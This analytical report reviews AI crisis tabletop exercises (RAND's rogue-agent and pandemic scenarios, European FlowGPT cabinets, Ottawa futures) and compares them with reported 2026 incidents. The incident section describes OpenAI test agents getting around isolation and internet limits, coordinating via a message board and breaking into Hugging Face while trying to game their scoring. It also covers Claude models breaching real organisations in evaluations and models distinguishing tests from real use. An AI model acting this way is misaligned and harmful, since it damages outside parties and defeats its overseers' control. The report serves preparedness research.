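| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread | Rapid cooperation necessary |

The United States could hardly mobilise forces against China around Taiwan while asking Chinese officials to help it shut down infected networks. A mistake in the first few days could therefore make the right response impossible later. Players in every run wanted a faster way to trace attacks involving AI, and a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also wanted a private channel for discussing an uncontrolled AI with the Chinese government, set up before any crisis.

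The scenario makes this problem easier by giving the players a confirmed answer after a week. A real investigation could take months or end in disagreement. The exercise didn't test what a president's advisers would do if one intelligence agency blamed China and another blamed a runaway AI.

The players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards stronger action and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. If real officials react the same way, an early estimate of how much damage could still follow might be as valuable as the name of the attacker.

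The players also looked for measures worth taking whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications
- isolating data centres that might be compromised
- preparing plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles

These are among the most useful results, because officials can work on them before they know who the attacker is. But "no-regret" is too generous for some of them. If the government cuts off a data centre that turns out to be clean, any hospital or bank that relies on it loses service needlessly. The players called some options no-regret before anyone had estimated the wider social and economic effects of their emergency measures, and they asked for those estimates.

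### What to switch off

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might be using, but they doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They wanted to switch off only the most dangerous systems, because stopping everything would achieve part of what the attacker wanted.

To do this, officials would have to know which machines are in use and where, and be able to reach the companies that make and operate them, some of which are abroad. They would also need a way to stop a machine whose software no longer obeys commands, so some players suggested building physical switches into the equipment. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights. The concerns are reasonable, since a switch that lets the government stop a vehicle in an emergency might also be used by an intruder or misused by officials.

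Similarly, the players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure systems before the attack reached them, but they didn't know which these were. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which covers whole industries. It doesn't show which pumping station to disconnect first, or whether the station can run without its computers.

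Robot Insurgency identified the shutdown as a problem, and its players asked for shutdown plans that would avoid catastrophic effects on the public. But it did not establish how long a city's water or power would last if officials went ahead with the shutdown. A water engineer could have helped with that question, just as ShakeOut's water panel helped work out which pipes would fail.

### Fighting the agents

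Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to attack them, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Vermeer (2025) later made a preliminary assessment of the feasibility and risks of such extreme measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*.

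The players also wanted to understand the agents' aims, since they couldn't bargain with or deter an opponent whose motives they didn't know. They asked for specialists who could capture copies of a model and study them quickly. Much of that expertise is in private companies, so some players suggested a standing arrangement with AI developers. In every run, at least some players thought the country would need AI to defend itself against AI attacks, and wanted a plan to keep developing it during one.

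Two groups discussed what the public should do. Some players thought civilians might have to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the response depended on. The players agreed that the government needed to have messages ready, but couldn't agree on what the messages should ask people to do.

All four groups recommended working closely with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group is reported to have pointed out that agents spread so widely would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks needed for this, and it asked for ready-to-use secure communications. The other three may have made the same mistake as some players in Cascadia Rising, whose plans relied on telephones that the earthquake would probably have disabled.

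Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. This is weak evidence about American readiness, because RAND's designers decided how far the agents had spread. It is better evidence of the players' priorities, which were mainly preparations before a crisis, including backups for finance, food and health care and a detailed response plan.

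### How the design shaped the findings

Running the same scenario several times shows which points recur, which a single large exercise can't do. A point that comes up in all four runs is less likely to be one forceful player's preoccupation. Fear of further attacks and the difficulty of a selective shutdown came up in all four, the public's reaction in two, and the loss of communications in one.

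But the groups were all responding to the same scenario. Its designers withheld the attacker's identity and then asked the players to consider it, so the four groups could hardly have avoided the question. In the scenario, the government was also already considering shutting down digital systems. The groups' agreement is a little like that of ShakeOut's four earthquake simulations, which all started from essentially the same rupture. The issues the players raised without prompting are more informative, such as the conflict between confronting China and asking for its help.

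RAND also wrote both turns in advance. A group that isolated every suspect data centre in the first turn would still learn a week later that the agents had spread around the world. The exercise therefore can't show whether early isolation would have worked. The players also had little time to explain their reasoning, since two hours divided among 12 or 13 people gives each at most ten minutes, even before subtracting the briefings.

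Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. The changes were sensible for an exercise meant to collect ideas, though they make comparisons between groups less exact.

### Viral Uplift

The pandemic exercise was larger, with 119 participants over ten runs, including senior officials, analysts and specialists in the subject. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a global pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

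Players disagreed about whether AI is a "force multiplier" that would make existing biological threats worse, or a "game changer" that could create kinds of threat that existing policies were never meant to handle. Governments could respond to a force multiplier mainly by strengthening what they already do. Players' views on this affected how drastic a response they thought reasonable.

The players also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restricting a model could reduce the danger from people no intelligence agency has noticed, but it would also affect scientists and companies with legitimate uses for it. The players debated how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Watching particular groups would leave most researchers alone, but it requires knowing whom to watch.

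The race for weapons also raised the question of when the United States should threaten or act against a government trying to acquire one. Deterrence has a limit in this scenario because the pandemic starts with an accident, and a government that fears retaliation can still run a laboratory carelessly.

The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, to detect outbreaks sooner. This is a good candidate for early investment even if the other disputes remain unsettled, because health officials need to find an outbreak quickly whether it began with an accident, an attack or an ordinary infection. The players also wanted better monitoring of who was acquiring biological weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Their ranking shows what a varied group of informed people would choose, but it doesn't estimate how many lives earlier warning would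 save.

NTI (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also held a tabletop exercise on the same subject, at the Munich Security Conference, for senior figures from government, industry and research. It wanted a more balanced discussion than the usual one between people who think AI is bound to be beneficial and those who expect catastrophe.

One part of the premise, that AI can contribute to creating a virus, has since become easier to defend. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) cites recent research in which scientists used AI to produce new viruses, and argues that governments still have time to build several layers of defence. The cited research doesn't show how likely an accidental release is, or that one would cause a pandemic.

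### The evidence behind the scenarios

Smith and colleagues call the possibility of AGI "technically credible but uncertain". They are more cautious about loss of control, and acknowledge that it is unclear how the risk would appear in practice. They included it because people often describe the risk as potentially very large. This is a fair reason to hold an exercise on loss of control, but it does not support the particular events in the scenario.

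They don't explain, for example, why the attack kills 26 people. They also don't estimate how many households lose water or electricity, how long repairs would take, or which failures would lead to others. Their report contains no model of the consequences and doesn't mention a panel of engineers who examined them. Its five references cover gaming, policy and the definition of AGI, and none is a technical study of power grids, water systems or cyberattacks.

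RAND has good reason not to publish a method of attack, but it could describe the consequences of an attack without explaining how it was carried out. ShakeOut and HayWired estimate how long people would go without water. An AI scenario could include similar estimates for a city whose water treatment plants had lost their control systems.

The report was peer reviewed. Smith and colleagues thank Mike Decker and Emily Yoder of RAND for their reviews, and RAND says that all its research reports undergo rigorous review. That is more than CISA's announcements offer about its scenario. But the RAND reviewers were assessing a report on what the players discussed, and Smith and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers judged the scenario's technical plausibility. There is also no published reasoning for an electrical engineer to check if they doubt that agents could take over a power system.

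Shenk and colleagues' summary of Viral Uplift doesn't mention any modelling of the pandemic either, though a short summary might have left it out. A pandemic scenario has an advantage for modelling, because epidemiologists already have models of how diseases spread and how many patients hospitals can treat. Designers could use these to work out the consequences without describing how anyone made the virus.

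The historical record is less helpful for Robot Insurgency. In another RAND publication, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of what strategists expected and have mostly been useful for limited, tactical purposes. He gives three reasons and thinks AI will affect each to a different degree. The opening attack in Robot Insurgency therefore goes well beyond what has happened before. A scenario may do that, as ARkStorm went beyond any storm that modern instruments had recorded, but it then needs to include the reasoning behind the larger event.

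In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) tell policymakers to expect hostile groups to use AI-enabled attacks, though they accept that nobody knows exactly what those attacks will be able to do or when. This supports the scenario's concern with AI-enabled attacks more than its ending, in which the agents are working for nobody.

An exercise about a human opponent is easier to base on past events. In the July 2026 exercise for members of Congress on a Taiwan crisis, an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. Its makers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. A critic can at least ask whether those operations are a good guide to future ones, whereas there is no comparable record of AI agents taking over factories.

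Lawson warns that when a scenario has little evidence behind it, news organisations can treat the scenario itself as a sign of danger, and readers can assume that serious people wouldn't rehearse something unlikely. His example is a RAND "Day After" study from 1996, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response. The case shows how a vivid scenario can give a poor idea of what a weapon will do, though the study was not a forecast and one case can't discredit the whole method.

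Lawson supports contingency planning in general. He mainly criticizes AI companies, which were reported in October 2026 to be running their own "day after" exercises and have an interest in influencing Congress. RAND doesn't sell AI models, although the funders of its AGI work include philanthropies concerned about AI risk, such as Open Philanthropy and Longview. RAND states on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

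Girven describes the goal of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". He rightly calls the results a growing body of evidence about how people reason under deep uncertainty. The responses of fifty players can provide evidence about what officials and analysts would worry about, but not about whether agents could take over a waterworks.

### The case for keeping the exercises light

RAND has good reasons to hold short, repeated discussions. Cascadia Rising took two years to prepare, and a scenario about AI could be out of date by then. A two-hour discussion can use current technology, and senior officials are more likely to attend it than a four-day exercise. RAND can also correct a weak scenario before the next group arrives. It makes sense to collect questions from many people before spending years trying to answer one of them, because so little is known about what an AI crisis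 would look like.

The same argument doesn't justify leaving out consequences altogether. AI capabilities change within months, but water pipes, hospital generators and fuel deliveries do not. A careful estimate of what happens to a city after a week without automatic controls would remain useful through several generations of AI models, and RAND could use it in many short exercises. It would also help players estimate how much harm their own shutdown would cause, which Robot Insurgency's players couldn't do.

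RAND has so far put more effort into reaching more people and covering more subjects. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of work, which could overwhelm existing support for the unemployed. RAND's European branch has also used the format with senior officials in three countries, as Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

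Smith and colleagues propose a more demanding way to repeat Robot Insurgency, with different conditions in future runs. Some players might be able to trace the attack quickly, or might have better-protected infrastructure, and RAND could compare their decisions with those of the first four groups. Other players might receive draft playbooks to criticise. If players who knew the attacker's identity on the first day still couldn't agree on what to shut down, the government would have a reason to put additional money into an inventory of machines instead of faster investigations.

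## Exercises for European and Canadian officials

RAND's European branch used an international scientific assessment of AI as the starting point for three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. This was a better basis than RAND had for its American exercises, in which players faced AI crises whose consequences no engineer had publicly worked out. The European branch's partners were the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Canadian officials had spent a day in spring 2025 considering several possible futures instead of responding to one crisis.

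### The FlowGPT scenario

Shamir and colleagues used RAND's two-turn Day After format. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the cabinet, for a total of 45 to 60 players. Most of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were analysts, so the European exercises are better evidence of how officials reason, although these officials were standing in for ministers.

In the first turn, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. FlowGPT is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable that exist, and the players' government has publicly backed and funded its developer. This support gives ministers some influence over the company, but also makes them reluctant to use that influence, because acting against the developer means admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company the country has treated as a strategic asset.

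In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears, as capable as FlowGPT and with few safety constraints. Its parameters are public, so anyone can run or alter it and its maker cannot withdraw it. The criminals can now use this model even if the cabinet persuaded FlowGPT's developer to shut them out.

In the second turn, restrictions on FlowGPT therefore lose most of their value, but any work to protect hospitals or power companies still helps, whichever model the criminals use.

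### What the Safety Report supports

The scenario's stated basis is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the evidence on what AI can do, its risks and how well safeguards work. Countries at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, commissioned the report series. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition and had full control of its content. Its advisory panel included nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union.

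No other public AI exercise has had such a broad scientific source. In their summary, Shamir and colleagues don't match individual events in the scenario to findings in the Safety Report, but readers can compare three of the scenario's main assumptions with the evidence.

The first is that criminals could use a leading model for attacks serious enough to need a cabinet's attention. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers already use AI in their operations, according to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review*. They also cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software and placed in the top 5 per cent of more than 400 teams. But they were uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because the cause of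 any increase is hard to prove. The Safety Report therefore gives stronger support for the criminals' use of FlowGPT than for the size of the crisis.

The evidence for a large crisis later grew stronger. In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI models were months away from being able to launch attacks that could overwhelm governments' and companies' defences, as Regan reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*. This was a forecast, and the public could not see all the intelligence behind it.

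The second assumption is that an open-weight model could match FlowGPT. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier publication in the same series, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On that estimate, a rival as good as FlowGPT was likely to appear within a year, though probably not in the same week. The update also supports the idea that criminals could misuse FlowGPT despite its safeguards. In tests, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time. A developer that monitors its users may notice repeated attempts and block them, but it can't when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

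The third assumption is that nobody can reliably assess how dangerous FlowGPT is. Fattahi (2026), a summary also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists among its main findings that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass and still be dangerous. The players' government also has an institutional problem, because it has no trustworthy way to make its own assessment. A new testing institute could reduce the government's dependence on the developer, but its staff would still have to deal with models that recognise tests.

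The least realistic part of the scenario is FlowGPT's origin. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Shamir co-wrote it, so at least one of the people behind the FlowGPT exercises knew of this gap. The Centre for Future Generations likewise judges, in *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, that the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, does not compete at the frontier. Europe has 5 to 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75 per cent for the United States.

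A European state-backed model would therefore probably be weaker than FlowGPT. That makes the second turn more plausible, because an open-weight model less than a year behind the frontier might already match a European one that is equally far behind. The first turn becomes less realistic, because the most dangerous model would probably belong to an American developer, over which a European cabinet would have much less influence. Before the intelligence alliance issued its warning, the Trump administration had ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of its most advanced models. In the exercise, officials practised managing a company that depended on them, but in a real crisis they might have to rely on one that is subject to US government orders.

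### Where the grounding stops

The Safety Report, which is about AI, helps a designer decide what the initial event in FlowGPT could be, roughly as the study of the San Andreas Fault did for ShakeOut. In their summary, Shamir and colleagues mention nothing like ShakeOut's expert panels. They don't specify which services fail, for how long, or how one failure leads to another, so a hospital manager would learn little about what to prepare for.

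The exercises and the Safety Report also share people and organisations. Stephen Clare co-wrote both. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report, is affiliated with Mila, and RAND was among the civil society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The designers therefore probably understood the science well, but the partners themselves were not an independent check on how the exercises turned it into a story. RAND did put the published report on the exercises through peer review.

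### When attacks become a national crisis

The most useful finding for emergency managers is that players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. All three groups discussed when AI-enabled cyberattacks stop being a routine problem for security staff and become a matter for the cabinet.

An earthquake usually makes it obvious whether to open the emergency centre. The ShakeOut earthquake begins at 10:00 a.m., and by 10:02 the need is clear to everyone in Los Angeles. By contrast, criminal cyberattacks happen every day, so an AI-driven increase may at first look like normal variation. Without a threshold, performance is also hard to evaluate, because evaluators can't time a response if nobody knows when the emergency began.

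The players wanted governments to agree on triggers in advance. The summary lists none, and they are hard to choose. A trigger based on the number of attacks might not be met by a single attack that closes a waterworks. One based on damage may come too late to prevent much of it. Requiring proof that AI was responsible could be the worst option, because Bengio and colleagues found it hard to separate AI's effect from other causes. China's four severity levels for AI incidents are meant for companies and don't specify when a cabinet should meet.

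Three groups in three countries had the same difficulty, so it is less likely to be peculiar to one government. But, as in Robot Insurgency, the design of the scenario may have prompted the discussion.

### Relying on the developer

Once the players accepted that they had a problem, they needed to know how dangerous FlowGPT was. They had only the developer's voluntary assessment and whatever other information it chose to share, and the developer had an interest in playing down the danger. The players wanted governments to have independent technical experts and formal arrangements for getting information from developers. They suggested that a government could use its funding and contracts to obtain more information. This would work best with a company like FlowGPT's developer and hardly at all with the anonymous users of an open-weight model.

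Much of Europe had this gap. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* argues that Europe has the legal authority to supervise frontier models but lacks a body that companies and security agencies trust to test them. The UK has such a body, the AI Security Institute. In June 2026, the German technology industry association Bitkom wrote in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* that the federal government did not know in enough detail what frontier models could do.

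Germany has started to fill the gap. Its National Security Council decided in June to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute, which began work in Berlin on 31 August, according to Fame Systems (2026). It is starting as a "virtual" institute, staffed from the federal cybersecurity office and the network regulator. There is no evidence that the FlowGPT exercise led to the decision. Bitkom pointed instead to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had alarmed people with no connection to the exercise.

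### Exposed infrastructure and slow talks

National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so players couldn't decide what to protect first. Their proposals included restricting access to the AI model and simulating attacks on critical systems to find weak points. Players in Robot Insurgency had the same problem.

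A government can do some of this work before a crisis. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes how officials held weekly sessions in which teams used frontier AI to search the government's public code for unknown vulnerabilities. Such a search can find a flaw in a tax website, but it doesn't cover privately owned pumping stations or show how long a town could manage if one stopped.

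The players also considered what to tell people, and preferred giving specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk over issuing a general warning or staying silent. NOAA and FEMA made a similar change to their briefing and used it in a real event, the Gannon Storm, whereas the European players could only judge which message sounded more useful.

The players disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the attacks with only a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. A small group protects secrets better, but criminals with an open-weight model can operate from countries outside it. The players thought international negotiations moved too slowly during the crisis, and they wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly.

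The exercises are weak evidence on how slow such talks would be, because the players all acted as cabinet members and discussed negotiations with other governments rather than conducting them. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. The players similarly saw the crisis as a chance to obtain money and political support for lasting preparations. However, a crisis could make governments willing to sign an agreement but leave them no time to write one, in which case diplomats would need a draft ready beforehand.

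Shamir and colleagues summarize the three sessions together and report no differences between countries. Differences would be informative because French officials could picture Mistral as FlowGPT's developer, while the Dutch have no comparable company to protect. If French players were noticeably slower to act against the developer, that would suggest that national pride affects safety decisions. If they weren't, the fictional government's investment in FlowGPT may have been enough to make players in every country equally reluctant.

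### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry met in Ottawa for a full day to discuss what advanced AI could mean for national security. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) presents the results. Participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them, so readers can't tell whether a particular worry came from government or industry.

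Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the futures from three uncertainties about AI in 2030. Progress could follow any of five paths, from a stall to exponential growth. People might or might not be able to control the most advanced systems. And the leading systems could belong to many developers, to two close rivals or to one:

5 paths × 2 levels of control × 3 groups of developers = 30 combinations

They chose five for discussion. Three of these involve superintelligence, an AI far better than people at most or all mental tasks.

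| Future in 2030 | State of AI | Main danger | A response particular to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little more capable than in 2026, but more reliable and widely used | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Faster adoption of reliable AI, with help for displaced workers |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, though not all | Accidents and too much dependence on AI | International limits on AI in critical infrastructure |
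| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | War between their owners | Agreements to prevent escalation |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Tyranny by its owner | Safeguards against one company or faction taking control |
| Rogue ASI | A superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction or permanent loss of power | The ability to stop anyone from building it |

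The selection favours extremes because Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought governments had neglected them, so it doesn't imply a three-in-five chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. They consider human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely, but they included two futures with such control because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. British planners would exclude some of the selected futures from a reasonable worst case.

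Some of the milder material has quickly become outdated. Precarious Precipice describes AI agents in 2030 that complete coding and engineering tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. According to Narayan, agents were already working alone for that long in summer 2026.

### What the groups noticed

The group discussing AI Stall concluded that the spread of existing systems would change national security even if no better ones were built. If many organisations come to rely on the same few AI systems, one failure could affect all of them at once. In the Precarious Precipice discussion, a participant warned that after "deep automatization" nobody would remember how to do the work by hand. This matters for any plan to switch off a compromised AI system, because people would have to take over its work.

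Comparing futures also exposed the participants' assumptions. They discussed the single superintelligence twice, once under American and once under Chinese control. Some called the Chinese version the worst thing that could happen and assumed that an American one would be less dangerous because the United States was Canada's ally. When asked what would happen if that alliance weakened, some replied that Canada could only hope to stay on good terms with Washington. The question of a weaker alliance might never have come up if the only scenario had involved a Chinese opponent.

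The Rogue ASI group considered extreme countermeasures, such as destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, but recognised that this could cause mass starvation and the loss of medical knowledge. They took Cold War plans for life after a nuclear attack as the closest precedent. Some doubted that any plan would help against an opponent whose methods people might be unable to imagine.

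In the closing session, participants asked which measurements would warn governments that AI was becoming dangerous, and what each warning should trigger. The European players had also asked for thresholds, but theirs were for deciding when attacks already under way had become a crisis. The Canadians wanted an alarm when AI reached a certain ability, possibly before anyone had been hurt. A government with only that kind of alarm could know that a dangerous model existed and still argue for days about whether a wave of hospital outages was an emergency.

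### Canada's recommendations

The main recommendation was that governments start preparing for the whole range of futures, including the arrival of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 per cent chance of this would make it irresponsible to have no plans, because so much would be at stake. They use the 5 per cent figure as an illustration, not an estimate. Their argument also depends on finding preparations that would work at a reasonable cost.

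They divided these preparations into two groups. "No regrets" measures, which would help in several futures, include monitoring AI incidents, agreeing on a coordinated emergency response, strengthening computer systems against attack, and keeping copies of essential knowledge in case the internet has to be shut down. "Necessary bets", such as stockpiles and non-digital backup systems for a loss of control, would matter mainly in one future.

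Planners would usually carry out the first group and only prepare the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to start on both as soon as possible, since a sudden advance might leave no time later. They call the cost relatively modest but give no figures. Some of the bets also conflict. The response to AI Stall calls for removing regulations that slow AI adoption, while the response to Precarious Precipice may require international limits on how much of society to automate. A government could draft both policies but couldn't fully carry out both at once.

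It is also unclear how much of this advice came from the participants. CIGI had described the futures in a paper it sent out beforehand, and the published conclusions don't necessarily reflect everyone's views. *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, an August 2026 commentary from the Network for Strategic Analysis, nevertheless treats the need to prepare within five years as the conclusion of an exercise that the Privy Council Office co-hosted. Readers could mistake that conclusion for the government's position.

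Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 shows little sign that the government adopted the advice. The strategy covers the economic benefits of AI at length but doesn't address security or military matters, according to the Network for Strategic Analysis' *Policy Forum Politique* (2026). The Privy Council Office may still have used the discussion in unpublished work.

### Several futures or one crisis

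Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) describes its scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions. Policy Horizons is the Canadian government's foresight organisation, and its staff led two of the groups in Ottawa. The method suits decisions that take years, such as whether to fund a testing institute or preserve manual skills. Planners ask whether each policy would still be worthwhile if the future turned out differently. Aartsma, Okano-Heijmans and van den Wijngaard (2025) did something similar for Dutch national security in *From plausible tomorrows to prompt action on AI*, using two uncertainties to create three futures.

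In a crisis exercise, officials work within one fixed future and say what they would do next. This can reveal that the cabinet has no threshold for acting or no source of information except the developer. Ottawa's participants endorsed emergency response protocols in general, but didn't have to decide whether an attack that morning was serious enough to use them. The FlowGPT players had to make that kind of decision, but their exercise couldn't show whether their choices would suit a world in which AI progress stalled or one country pulled far ahead.

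Planners could use a range of futures to choose which crises to rehearse, and they could discover in a rehearsal that a supposedly "no regrets" measure has drawbacks nobody had considered.

### Carrying out the decisions

The European and Canadian participants did not have to carry out any of their decisions. If a cabinet orders restrictions on FlowGPT, its lawyers have to find the legal authority, the developer has to identify the right users, and any hospital that loses access needs another way to do the work. In an exercise, officials can assume all of this happens. That authority may also be incomplete. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the EU's existing rules on cybersecurity and AI only partly address the risks of AI agents, with gaps in how organisations deploy, monitor and secure them.

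Cyber Europe 2026, a larger exercise, included more of the people who would respond to a real incident. It brought together more than 5,000 participants from national cybersecurity agencies, other public bodies and private companies on 10 and 11 June. They responded to simulated attacks on rail and maritime transport, and used the EU's updated plan for cyber crises and its Cybersecurity Reserve for the first time, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). A similar exercise could test whether an order from a FlowGPT cabinet would reach a railway's control room, and whether staff there still knew how to run the trains without AI.

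## The AI incidents and tests of 2026, set against the exercises

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had acted against real outside organisations during security tests. Their accounts describe no injuries and no failed public services, so these events are more like small earthquakes than the one in the ShakeOut scenario. But the accounts show who noticed the events, how long that took and who was told, details that scenario writers previously had to guess.

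### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, working as agents, could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and data.

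Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

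Many of the agents had test tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for another way to pass. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for answers. Most agents already had the correct answers but expected the scorer to reject any they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating, so the break-in could not have raised their scores, and an investigator could not have identified them by asking who stood to gain.

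The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of its code and saw some internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or data.

### Who knew, and when

The timeline below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer technical report that OpenAI published the same day, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

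| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the leaders of the response don't realise how significant the agents' messages are |
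| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which detected the break-in itself, announces it and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and stops the test |
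| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their investigations |

In an exchange on 17 July, OpenAI asked whether it was a victim, three days before it found out that its own agents were responsible. A scenario writer might have cut this exchange because it seemed contrived.

People at OpenAI noticed something wrong three times before the break-in, first about six weeks earlier. The information didn't reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests. Staff in Cascadia Rising's emergency centres had a similar problem. They had plenty of facts but no clear idea which ones their leaders needed.

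OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, the test had kept running. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence that they would catch a different one.

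The government's part is harder to trace. Hugging Face didn't say which law enforcement agencies it had told. On 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had notified the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity, and the FBI declined to comment. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. OpenAI's account of its initial response lists lawyers, a security company, outside researchers and the affected businesses as partners, but no government agency. Some contacts may have stayed private, but on the public evidence officials were informed about the incident and did not help to manage it.

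The break-in's status also depended on which official definition was applied. The OECD's incident monitor classified it as an AI incident because it harmed property. The monitor's entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated the day before OpenAI came forward. California, OpenAI's home state, said the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, Mission Local reported.

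California's emergency services office does have a way to learn about unreleased models. Under the same law, large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Summaries that far apart can help the office plan, but they could come too late to help it respond to a break-in like this one, which was over in three days. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI itself asked for the law to require monitoring of models during development.

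### Anthropic's four incidents

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching their records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

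Anthropic's first search missed a set of records. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found a fourth incident, which dated from January. They then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

In each case, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access. The model was in fact connected, because of a set-up mistake that neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests had noticed.

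| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
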